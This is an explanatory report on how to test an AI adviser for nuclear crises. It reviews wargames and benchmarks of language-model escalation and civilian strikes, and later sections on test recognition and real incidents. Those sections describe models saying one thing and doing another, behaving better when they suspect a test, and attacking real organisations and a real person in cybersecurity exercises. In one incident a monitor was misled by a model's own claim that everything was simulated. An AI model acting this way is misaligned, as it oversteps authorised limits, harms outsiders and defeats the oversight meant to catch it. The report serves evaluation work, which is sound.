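In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of different models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation and forecast the other's next move. Each then announced an intention, called the signal, and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the signal. The 30 possible actions were ranked from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities, but the models saw only descriptions of them, without numbers. The score was territory, which a side generally gained by acting more forcefully than its opponent.

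Comparing a model's signals with its actions shows how often it does what it announces. GPT-5.2 did so about 75 per cent of the time, Claude 72 per cent and Gemini 50 per cent. Claude's low-level actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but 70 per cent of its middle-level actions and 60 per cent of its high-level ones went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 once described a campaign of several nuclear strikes as "controlled". Someone testing the crisis adviser should therefore grade an option by what it would involve, and ignore reassuring words such as "limited" in its title.

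Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of the game against itself. Payne's percentages correspond to these counts:

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Limited nuclear strike or higher | 12 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Threat to destroy cities or higher | 9 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
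| Full nuclear war | 0 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

Payne uses the figure of 95 per cent for two different things, so it is easy to misquote. It is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, and also the share that saw "tactical nuclear use". The second figure covers every move ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike, including two higher-ranked types of move that are only threats. It can safely be read to mean that in 20 of the 21 games, at least one side made a move ranked at least as high as a limited nuclear strike. Such moves were still a small part of play. Payne counts 28 that had a following turn, out of roughly 650 moves in all.

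Payne also built accidents into the game. Whenever a side chose nuclear signalling or anything higher, the program could replace that choice with an action one to three rungs further up. The chance was 5, 10 or 15 per cent, rising with the assessed risk of miscalculation. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, about what these settings would produce regardless of who played. A game with 20 moves that each carry a 10 per cent chance of an accident has an 88 per cent chance of at least one. The accident count therefore doesn't measure how often models escalate by mistake.

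Both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars were accidents of this kind. It chose a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, and the program raised both choices to the top rung. Some of Payne's footnotes still describe the full nuclear wars as GPT-5.2's choices. Only Gemini chose full nuclear war, on the fourth turn of a game.

The models' behaviour after an accident is better evidence. The program told the affected side that its move had been unintended and prompted it to consider saying so. No model told its opponent that the move was an accident, and the opponents treated accidents as deliberate aggression. This suggests testing the crisis adviser by describing a missile that its own side has fired by mistake and counting how often its options include telling the other government.

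GPT-5.2 seemed to escalate much further when games had a deadline. It played six sides in open-ended games and made a move ranked at least as high as a nuclear strike on only one of them. In games with a deadline, it did so on all eight sides it played. Its typical highest move rose from deploying tactical nuclear weapons to threatening cities, while Claude's stayed about the same. An evaluator who tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have judged it the most cautious of the three models.

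Payne's design cannot show that the deadline alone caused this, because the scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming stories. One warned that the opponent might launch within hours and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". Another said that losing would end the country's independence. Payne mentions earlier rounds of the first scenario in which GPT-5.2 held back when no deadline was enforced. This suggests that the deadline itself mattered, but Payne gives no figures for those rounds. An evaluator could isolate the deadline's effect by running the same scenario with and without a sentence saying that the minister must decide in 20 minutes.

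No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when it was losing. Payne finds this alarming, but the rules explain at least part of it, since a side won by gaining ground and nothing rewarded it for avoiding war. The number of games is also small. Claude played 14 sides without full nuclear war, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19 per cent.

### Attacks on civilians

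*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted Rivera and colleagues' wargame to count strikes on civilians. In each game, one model played all six invented countries for 14 turns, and each country could take three actions a turn from a list of 30. Drinkall ran the game 30 times with each of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, setting the conflict in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

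Gemini struck a purely civilian target, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, in 16.7 per cent of its games. GPT-4o did so in about a third and Llama in 66.7 per cent. These strikes did not vary significantly by region. All three models also struck bridges, power stations and other sites that serve both civilians and armies, about 15 to 17 times a game.

The rates are much smaller per action. A game had 252 actions if every country used all its turns, so Gemini's average of 0.9 civilian strikes per game is one in every 280 actions. A test of 100 separate questions would probably have missed these strikes, yet one game in six contained at least one. The strikes also became deadlier as the games went on. Drinkall used three past attacks to assign an expected number of civilian deaths to each type of civilian or shared target, and the average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns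 to 27.7 in the last five.

Half of the 30 actions were strikes, and Drinkall acknowledges that this may have encouraged violence. But a player choosing actions at random would have hit about 42 purely civilian targets a game, so the models were clearly avoiding them most of the time. No humans played the game, so we can't tell whether officers would have done better.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

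In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) returned to asking models single questions, this time a great many of them. The team was again from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models. Scale AI also builds planning software for the US military, so it helps that the team published its scenarios, prompts and answers for others to check.

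Experts wrote 151 scenarios: 76 on escalation and 25 each on arms control, non-proliferation (stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons), and proliferation (whether to build them). In one escalation scenario, an enemy has destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal with conventional strikes. The model must recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers made 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They gave each prompt to eight models five times, shuffling the options each time, and collected 380,560 responses.

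The table gives the results for escalation and arms control, with every scenario counting equally.

| Model | No escalation | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Same escalation answer in all five runs | Declined arms control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 9.9% | 0% | 47% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 19.6% | 0.75% | 25% | 53% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55% | 7.7% | 0.65% | 49% | 41% |
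| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 11.3% | 1.93% | 72% | 69% |
| GLM-4.7 | 32% | 21.9% | 0.98% | 31% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 15.1% | under 0.01% | 47% | 44% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 9.0% | 0.74% | 36% | 48% |
| Qwen3-235B | 45% | 14.6% | 0.89% | 37% | 52% |

Models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of their escalation answers. Actual use stayed under 2 per cent for every model. Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, about once in 52 answers. It was the most consistent model too, so repeating the question would not have made it look unreliable.

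Gemini's rate also gives little indication of which scenarios are dangerous. If a model always chose nuclear use in one of the 76 scenarios and never in the others, its rate would be 1.3 per cent. Gemini's 1.93 per cent could come from two or three scenarios that it reliably gets wrong, which an operator might guard against, or from occasional errors across many, which would be harder to prevent.

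GPT-5.2 almost never chose nuclear use in this benchmark, but in Payne's wargames with deadlines it always reached a move ranked as high as a nuclear strike. The wargames had an opponent, a score and a clock. Anyone who saw only one of these results would have badly misjudged the model.

### Repeated runs, countries and pressure

On average across the eight models, a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. For 24 per cent of them, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this most, and 78 per cent of its nuclear answers came from prompts where it also gave non-nuclear ones. A staff officer who consulted such a model once would get a recommendation that depended partly on luck. It is harder to say whether 43 per cent is bad, because nobody has put the same scenarios to officers twice.

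Across all models, the share of nuclear options was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States, although the scenarios were otherwise identical. For GLM, it was 55 per cent for North Korea and 13 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, since some states do threaten early nuclear use, and a quarter of the answers for China that they reviewed by hand mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. A British evaluator needs the figures for Britain, which ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 22 per cent for GLM, rather than an average over nine countries.

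The effect also does not carry over from one test to another. In the 2025 foreign-policy benchmark, models favored escalation more when advising the United States than when advising Russia. In the nuclear benchmark, the United States had the lowest rate of nuclear options and Russia the third highest. These results do not contradict each other, since the models and options differed, but they are a reason to measure the effect separately for each use. If staff ask the adviser what an enemy is likely to do, the evaluator should also test it with the enemy's name in the prompt.

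Added pressure had a smaller effect on average. The researchers added one sentence saying the situation threatened the country's survival and another raising the idea of a strategic nuclear strike. Frightened officials would say much the same things to an AI adviser in a real crisis. The share of nuclear options rose significantly for three models, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. DeepSeek's share rose by half, from 16 to 24 per cent.

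### What zero nuclear use can prove

Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use in 29,580 escalation answers, but those answers came from only 76 scenarios, each repeated with different countries, wordings and runs. If the scenarios are the independent trials, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its true rate at 3 ÷ 76, or about 4 per cent, so the test cannot rule out that Claude would recommend a nuclear strike in one new crisis in 26. If each answer were an independent trial, the upper bound would be about one in 9,900.

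The effective number of trials is between 76 and 29,580. Claude launched no nuclear strikes from which to estimate it, but it made nuclear threats often enough to use those instead. Even 29,580 trials would be too few to show that the strike rate is below the adviser's limit of one in 100,000. The 4 per cent figure also applies only to situations like the ones two experts devised and wrote in English, and a model's choices can change with the language it reasons in.

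### Advice in peacetime

The other three subjects mostly concern advice given in peacetime. Models declined to cooperate with arms-control agreements in 41 to 72 per cent of answers. Caution in a crisis did not predict support for treaties. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation but declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. Gemini, which most often chose no escalation, declined 69 per cent of the time.

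Part of this comes from the two-option format. When a sample of prompts was rerun with "None of the above" added, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on conditions, as a diplomat might well have done. The order of the options also mattered. Llama picked whichever arms-control option came second 65 per cent of the time, as if position alone decided about three answers in ten. Shuffling the options cancels this bias in the average, but not in the single answer an officer might read.

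On non-proliferation, every model mostly chose the middle level of intervention, which in the paper's worked example means covert sabotage of another country's nuclear materials. That scenario mentions diplomatic and economic measures, but none of the three options includes them. DeepSeek recommended them by answering with an option "D" that did not exist, and the researchers recorded this as a failure. An evaluator who only counted failures would have missed this answer, the most peaceful one available. The example also swaps the texts for no intervention and high intervention, so anyone who reuses the data should check whether it contains the same error.

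On proliferation, 99 to 100 per cent of each model's answers advised against building nuclear weapons. This is only limited reassurance, because every prompt included a sentence reporting local officials' opinions, such as a concern that the plan would violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the study had no prompts without such a sentence for comparison.

### Simple changes that reduce escalation

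Since wording can make a model more likely to use force, it may also make force less likely. Elbaum and Panter tested this with Rivera and colleagues' wargame, using a small open model, Mistral-7B, and ten games per setting. They lowered the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word. They also added short instructions, including one to think through ways to de-escalate before acting.

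| Setting | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Instruction to balance aims against risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

A 50-word summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8 per cent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Still, a ministry would be foolish not to try changing a model's average behaviour, since their results show that it can do so in an afternoon and at no cost.

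The results are much weaker evidence about rare disasters. With the original settings, the model took about six nuclear actions over the ten games, and with the de-escalation instruction it took none. But countries in one game react to each other, so all six could have come from two games. If nuclear use happens in two games out of ten on average, ten games will contain none about 11 per cent of the time by chance.

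Lowering the temperature also has a drawback, because it makes the model give its most likely answer almost every time. This nearly eliminates rare bad answers when the most likely one is sound, but if the most likely answer is dangerous, nearly every officer who asks will get it.

An instruction to de-escalate could also lead the adviser to play down a real attack. Elbaum and Panter point out that some escalation is desirable, and their game did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. Evaluators should therefore test any such instruction on scenarios with a real threat and count the missed warnings. If the instructions are later edited, the count of clean tests has to start again from zero.

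### A procedure for the crisis adviser

Several of these steps follow Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), which recommends practices for questions that have no correct answer.

1. Collect as many different scenarios as possible, including treaties, negotiations and other peacetime work. Test the adviser with its real standing instructions and documents, because the bare model may behave differently.
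2. Run each scenario at least five times. Where the test lists options, shuffle them on every run and include "none of these" with space to explain. Read the refusals and failures instead of discarding them.
3. Change one thing at a time: the state the adviser serves, the deadline, a sentence of pressure from a senior official. Where the answer swings, note which change caused it.
4. Report each subject separately, and list the worst scenarios by name beside the averages. Run those scenarios several hundred more times to see whether the bad answer is a habit or a fluke.
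5. Turn the worst scenarios into wargames, with an opponent that reacts. Count games as trials, not turns, and keep any accidents that the program causes apart from the model's own choices.
6. Work out the upper bound from the number of scenarios. With 400 of them and no dangerous answer, it is about 0.75 per cent, which is 750 times the adviser's limit. A test of this size is good for finding dangerous situations and comparing models, but it cannot show that the adviser meets the limit.
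7. Put the same scenarios to staff officers before they have seen any of the adviser's answers. Ask several officers about each one, since experts disagree, and ask some of them again a month later to learn how often people change their minds.

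## Checking whether simulated crises predict real ones

Scenarios and wargames show how the crisis adviser handles invented crises. The government needs to know how it would handle a real one, but there is no record of it doing so. An evaluator can still identify ways the adviser might behave differently in a real crisis and design a check for each.

### When the model treats the task as a game

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested whether the language of a prompt changes a model's advice. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to discuss nuclear use when asked outright. When Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game, all nine models played.

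In the game, Alpha and Beta compete for a resource called oranium. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, Beta cannot retaliate, and Alpha wins at once if it launches. Touchent fixed the first nine rounds in advance, and the model chose Alpha's tenth move on a scale from 0 (pass) to 10 (launch). Each model played three versions of the game 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. The prompts never mentioned civilians or ethics. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a launch for five of the models, with English first and Japanese second.

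| Model | Alpha losing badly | Score tied | Alpha winning easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% / 0% | 33% / 0% | 7% / 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

GPT-5.2 and the four models not shown launched in at least two-thirds of runs in every language. For the others, the language they reasoned in mattered more than the language of the prompt. In the version where Alpha was winning easily, Touchent told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. With an English prompt, it launched in 93 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the figures were 80 and 7 per cent. Touchent suspects that Japanese text about nuclear weapons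 focuses more on their victims, and the Japanese answers raised moral concerns far more often. A Claude model translated the prompts, which may have affected the results, though Gemini showed a similar effect.

These figures do not mean that Claude Sonnet would recommend a real strike 93 per cent of the time, because the game had no penalty for launching, as GPT-5.2 noted when explaining one of its launches. But the framing clearly has a very large effect, since Claude Sonnet refused a question about nuclear use yet launched in nearly every English run of a tied game. An evaluator can measure this effect by presenting the same facts as a board game, a staff exercise and the kind of memo crisis staff really send. If the answers differ, the memo version is the best guide to how the system would behave in real use. The adviser also needs testing in every language its users write in, and in the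 language it reasons in if the vendor can set that.

Some models behave more consistently than others between games and realistic cases. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 or nothing, then put similar choices into realistic settings, such as investing teachers' pensions. Most of the five models they compared in these settings still mainly picked the option with the higher average payoff, so the abstract gambles predicted their choices fairly well. Claude Opus 5 became strongly cautious in six of the realistic cases, often because it considered consequences that the numbers left out. The researchers tested only even odds, but a crisis adviser would face a tiny chance of an extreme loss, and they point out that safety depends more on how models treat that kind of gamble.

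### When the model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, in which case the results would overstate how well it behaves in real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about each one, such as whether the person seemed to need the answer or only to be scoring it. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest. A similar study by Needham and colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 0.83.

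A model may recognise a test when asked about it without having noticed it unprompted. Li and colleagues treat a model's answer to a direct question as an upper limit on its awareness, and the suspicions it mentions in its own reasoning as a lower limit. The two limits can be far apart. The British government's AI Security Institute gave models simulated hacking exercises to see whether they would attack outsiders. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 suspected a test of its conduct in 2 per cent of runs, but identified one 45 per cent of the time when asked afterwards.

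This matters most when a test comes back clean. Let a be the share of scenarios that the model recognises, and assume the worst case, in which it never misbehaves in those. Then

observed error rate = (1 − a) × error rate when it does not suspect a test

If the crisis adviser gets through 400 scenarios without a dangerous answer, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.75 per cent on its error rate. If it recognised 45 per cent of the scenarios, only 220 count and the bound rises to about 1.4 per cent. If it recognised 90 per cent, 40 count and the bound is 7.5 per cent.

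Test awareness also makes it hard to judge whether models have improved. In the institute's exercises, Mythos 5 carried out the most serious kind of unauthorised attack in 60 per cent of runs, and three later Claude models did so in 1 per cent or fewer. But the later models also suspected a test much more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was real. The AI evaluator METR (2026) raised the same problem after testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about its test environment. If future models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection, and it thinks tests before release cannot show whether they had without deep access to the developer's systems.

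An evaluator can mix the test scenarios with records of ordinary consultations and ask the adviser to tell them apart. If it does much better than chance, the scenarios need rewriting. Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI does, helps only partly. Li and colleagues regenerated up to the last nine messages of each conversation, and the models' ratings still depended on which model had written the rest. They recommend using records from the same family of models as the one under test. But a crisis staff would have such records only from peacetime, and a dramatic crisis may look like a test no matter how well it is written.

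### When the model takes reality for a test

In 1979 American officers briefly faced a test scenario that looked like a real attack. A model can make the opposite mistake and treat a real crisis as a test. If the crisis adviser goes through 400 invented crises for every real one and judges by frequency alone, it would assume that each one is a test. It would be right 400 times out of 401, but wrong about the real crisis.

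Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models missed or disregarded the difference between an exercise and the real world. All four happened in cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open, and they broke into outside organisations' computer systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three, found among 141,006 test runs, and attributed them mainly to the faulty set-up, since the models had "arguably reasonably" taken what they found for part of the exercise.

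In September Anthropic added the fourth incident and withdrew much of that explanation, which had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. After replaying the incidents with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. Mythos 5 kept going when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

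Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. In replays, it engaged with the company's system 69 per cent of the time, and evidence that the business had existed for years barely changed that rate. A notice on the system forbidding access cut the rate to 23 per cent, and a direct instruction cut it to zero. A ministry might therefore restrain an AI adviser more effectively by stating what it must never do than by telling it that a crisis is real.

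Järviniemi and colleagues also replayed a separate incident that the British institute had with Mythos 5 in July. They added up to 16 corrections to the model's notes, indicating that its target was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued its attack in every run, though when asked directly, it usually said that doing so would harm a real person. Five other models showed the same gap between answers and actions, but for three of them the gap nearly vanished when the researchers reworded the question. An adviser's answers about what it would do are therefore weak evidence of what it would draft.

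The same reasoning can also mislead a second program that checks the model. Anthropic had a monitor review the Mythos 5 incident afterwards, and it flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the model had written in its reasoning that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Any program that checks the crisis adviser's summaries should read the summaries and the original reports, but not the adviser's explanation of them.

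These were hacking exercises that told models to attack something, and Järviniemi and colleagues do not claim that their findings extend to other work. But the mistake also occurs in ordinary use. OpenAI reported that one of its models showed signs of thinking it was in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of internal use. At that rate, the crisis adviser would mistake about eight real consultations a year for a simulation. The evaluator can check whether this affects the adviser's options by giving it the same crisis with labels ranging from "exercise" to "live", including some versions with conflicting signs. Anthropic admits that it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise with such mixed signals before the incidents. The adviser should offer the same options in every version, because otherwise staff would rehearse with different advice from what they would get in a real crisis.

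### When the tested model is not the deployed system

Touchent's results show that a small change in instructions can make a deployed system behave unlike the bare models that Jensen and colleagues tested. When Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet launched in 40 per cent of English runs. Adding an instruction to do all its reasoning in English raised this to 93 per cent. An office manager might well add this instruction so that staff could read the reasoning.

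Tests can also differ from real crises in how long the model is used. When a conversation grows too long for a model to take in at once, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary, usually written by the model itself. In the British incident, the summary called real people "personas" and parts of the real world a "sim", and the model then worked from that summary. A crisis staff using the adviser continuously for a fortnight might encounter this problem every day, but a test made up of single questions would never reveal it. Some test scenarios should therefore run long enough to force several summaries, and someone should compare each summary with the messages it replaced.

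Two versions of a model may also share a name. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised accepting that some tasks are impossible. It released the other because staff found it more usable and its slightly worse results in tests of conduct were within the usual variation. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out this training was a mistake and probably made the model behave worse. An evaluator who had tested the unreleased version would have tested the wrong model without knowing it. Vendors can also update a model without notice and keep the same name, as Touchent points out.

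In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency rightly proposes testing models under mission conditions and approving them for specific uses, instead of declaring them safe for government in general. The article's claim that the best-performing AI is also the safest is much weaker, because a system can score better on average while making more of the rare, serious errors.

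The evaluator can detect differences by running one fixed set of scenarios on the bare model and again through the interface the staff use, with the same version, documents and filters they have, and repeating both runs after every change. To have an 80 per cent chance of noticing that forceful options have risen from 10 to 15 per cent of answers, the evaluator needs about 700 scenarios in each run. A set that size would not reveal a rise from one dangerous answer in 100,000 to two.

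### When there is no correct answer

Military officers reviewed a sample of Jensen and colleagues' scenarios and judged all of them valid. That is evidence that the situations are plausible, but no one can say which response to them is correct. The researchers did not collect expert answers for comparison, partly because experts can disagree so starkly that a great many answers would have been needed. Even classifying an answer can be difficult. Models also proposed their own courses of action, and the two experts who had written the scenarios reviewed 40 of these proposals separately. Both matched the proposal to the model's usual choice in 20 cases, and only one did in another eight.

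Few historical crises provide a reliable answer for grading a model's advice. A model's training data probably includes accounts of Stanislav Petrov's 1983 decision to treat a missile warning as a false alarm, so a question based on it partly tests memory. An evaluator can disguise the case by changing the countries, the numbers and the order of events, but one good outcome still doesn't prove that the judgment behind it was good. Petrov's doubts were reasonable, but another officer might have had the same doubts during a real attack.

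Even without correct answers, the evaluator can check whether a summary keeps the number of missiles and the source of the report, and whether a list of options includes one without force. For the rest, ten officers could judge each answer independently, and the evaluator could count it as dangerous only if at least nine reject it. This rule misses some bad advice, but it prevents one evaluator's views on deterrence from deciding the result. Where the officers split evenly, the evaluator can check whether the adviser presents the disagreement or makes one confident recommendation without mentioning it.

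### When the opponent adapts

Beta's moves in Touchent's game were fixed, which made it possible to isolate the effect of language but meant that the model could not provoke a response. Payne's models responded to each other and could bluff by announcing one thing and doing another. However, they could not forge the other side's intelligence reports or spend months studying how it behaved, as a real government could.

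An adversary's simplest aim would be to make the adviser misread the situation. Two invented reports sent through separate channels might make a military exercise look like an attack, and a state preparing a real attack might supply signs of a routine exercise. In hacking exercises, Mythos 5 kept explaining away good evidence against a conclusion it had already reached, which suggests that such deception could work. Those exercises cannot show whether a model would do the same with intelligence reports. To find out, an evaluator can take the reports from an ordinary day, replace one with a forgery, then two, then five, and note when the adviser's main conclusion changes. If it changes after one forgery, the system is too easily fooled, but a system that never changes its conclusion would also ignore a true warning.

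An opponent could also learn the adviser's habits. If the adviser always proposes a naval movement after radar jamming, a government that wants an excuse for a confrontation could jam radar to prompt that movement. A team of people can imitate this by playing one scenario repeatedly against the same version of the adviser and keeping notes between games. If they provoke a dangerous option in 2 per cent of their first fifty games and 30 per cent of their last fifty, the first figure would be a poor guide to a real crisis with an opponent who has prepared for it.

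### What imperfect simulations can still show

Defenders of simulated tests can accept all of this and still argue that the tests reveal unstable systems and rule out bad ones. They are largely right about instability. If the adviser recommends talks in one run and a nuclear threat in the next, or changes its advice when the language changes, an evaluator can see the problem without knowing the correct answer or simulating a crisis perfectly. The far greater detail of a real crisis might steady the answers, but the evaluator can check this by repeatedly asking the deployed system the same question with a full day's real reports attached.

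Ruling systems out needs more care, because the artificial setting may cause a bad answer. A launch recommendation from the deployed system in the memo version is good grounds for rejecting it, but a launch in a board game with no penalty for launching is not. A vendor may reply that the model knew it was in a simulation. Anthropic accepts a version of this argument for its own replicas, since a model that spots a clumsy imitation has drawn the right conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting the bad behaviour anyway, because models have also mistaken real people and systems for simulated ones. Their rule is better for a crisis adviser, since a model that gives reckless advice whenever it suspects an exercise may give the same advice when it mistakes a real crisis for one.

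Rankings of models are less reliable. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, through a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra had about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. In the British institute's hacking exercises, Astra carried out the most serious kind of attack in 32 per cent of runs and Sol in 7 per cent. The tests measured different things, and in 89 per cent of the institute's runs Astra's reasoning contained a statement that the results were fabricated. Which model a buyer picked as safer could have depended on which test they had seen.

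Exact rates are the simulation results least likely to hold in real use, and a clean result in simulation doesn't show that real use will be safe. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal that misbehaviour as severe as that of the incidents was possible. The evaluator can at least measure how far off the simulations are for common errors. Before staff start using the adviser, the evaluator would forecast from simulated peacetime consultations how often it will omit a source or turn "possibly" into "probably", and then count those errors during the first three months of real use. If the peacetime forecast is wrong by a factor of five, the forecast for a nuclear crisis deserves at least as much doubt.

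## Testing the people and the system together

The limit of one dangerous error in 100,000 consultations assumes that the officers and the minister stop 99 per cent of the crisis adviser's dangerous errors. Tests of the model alone, however realistic, cannot show whether they do. Human review is a barrier with a failure rate of its own, which someone has to measure:

residual rate = rate of dangerous outputs × chance that reviewers miss one

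The invented adviser makes one dangerous error in 10,000 consultations. If reviewers miss one in 100 of these errors, a false summary gets past them about once in 1,000 years. If hurried reviewers miss one in ten, it happens about once a century. To keep to the government's allowance with hurried reviewers, the adviser could make only one dangerous error in 1,000,000 consultations instead of one in 100,000, and the evaluator would need 3 million error-free trials instead of 300,000.

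Testing the people takes far fewer trials than testing the model. By the rule of three, reviewers who catch 30 planted errors in a row probably miss fewer than one in 10, and reviewers who catch 300 in a row probably miss fewer than one in 100. Planting 270 more errors can therefore remove the need for 2.7 million trials of the model, provided that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

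### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites Iranian state media's figure of 168 children and 14 adults killed. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* gives Amnesty International's count of 156 dead, including 120 children.

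The Pentagon began a full investigation in March but has not published its report. Officials say it has been nearly complete for months, and The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* describes plans to delay it until after the elections at the earliest. Most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from unnamed officials, some of them involved in the investigation. Their accounts agree on the main points, but some may prefer to blame software or their superiors.

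The chain of errors began with an outdated record. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main American database still listed the site as military. Satellite images show a fence and a separate school entrance by 2016, and a football pitch and brightly painted walls in 2018. An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019, but logged them in a system not connected to the main database. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, reports CNN's finding that analysts updated records of mobile and higher-threat sites first and left fixed sites like this one largely unverified.

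American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and The New Indian Express reports that staff had only days to assess and approve that many. If they had three days, a single team working around the clock would have had about four minutes per target. Officials told Bloomberg that preparing lists of proposed targets took several minutes with Maven, compared with hours in past conflicts.

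Some staff at Central Command, which carried out the strike, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not explain why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts said the government is primarily responsible for data quality, but that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract says.

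Central Command also had a team whose job was to look for civilians, but it had shrunk from ten people to one after the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian-harm units. ProPublica reports that the command later refilled "a handful" of the posts to help with the Iran campaign. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether one would have caught the mistake. According to Stars and Stripes (2026), the Pentagon's inspector general wrote in May that after the cuts the department "may not comply" with a civilian-harm policy that federal law requires.

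The accounts differ on the role of warnings, which matters for testing. In Bloomberg's account, staff relied on Maven for a warning that it did not provide. CNN's sources say that warnings existed in the targeting databases and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency". Both could be true if the warnings appeared in one program and staff worked mainly in another. A better warning would have helped in Bloomberg's account, but in CNN's the commanders already had one.

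The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports a third account, from a United Nations fact-finding mission. The mission concluded that the United States relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site and failed to verify it adequately. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

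### What a test of Maven alone would have missed

If an evaluator had tested Maven before the war by giving it accurate records and checking that it sorted and displayed them correctly, Maven could have passed. The table compares such a test with one that includes the people.

| Reported failure | Test of the software alone | Test that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The database listed a school as a military site | Misses it if the test records are accurate | Plant outdated records among the real ones |
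| The 2019 note never reached the targeting staff | Misses it, since the note was in another system | Enter a correction and see who receives it |
| Commanders bypassed warnings | Counts the warnings as a success | Count the warnings that commanders override when rushed |
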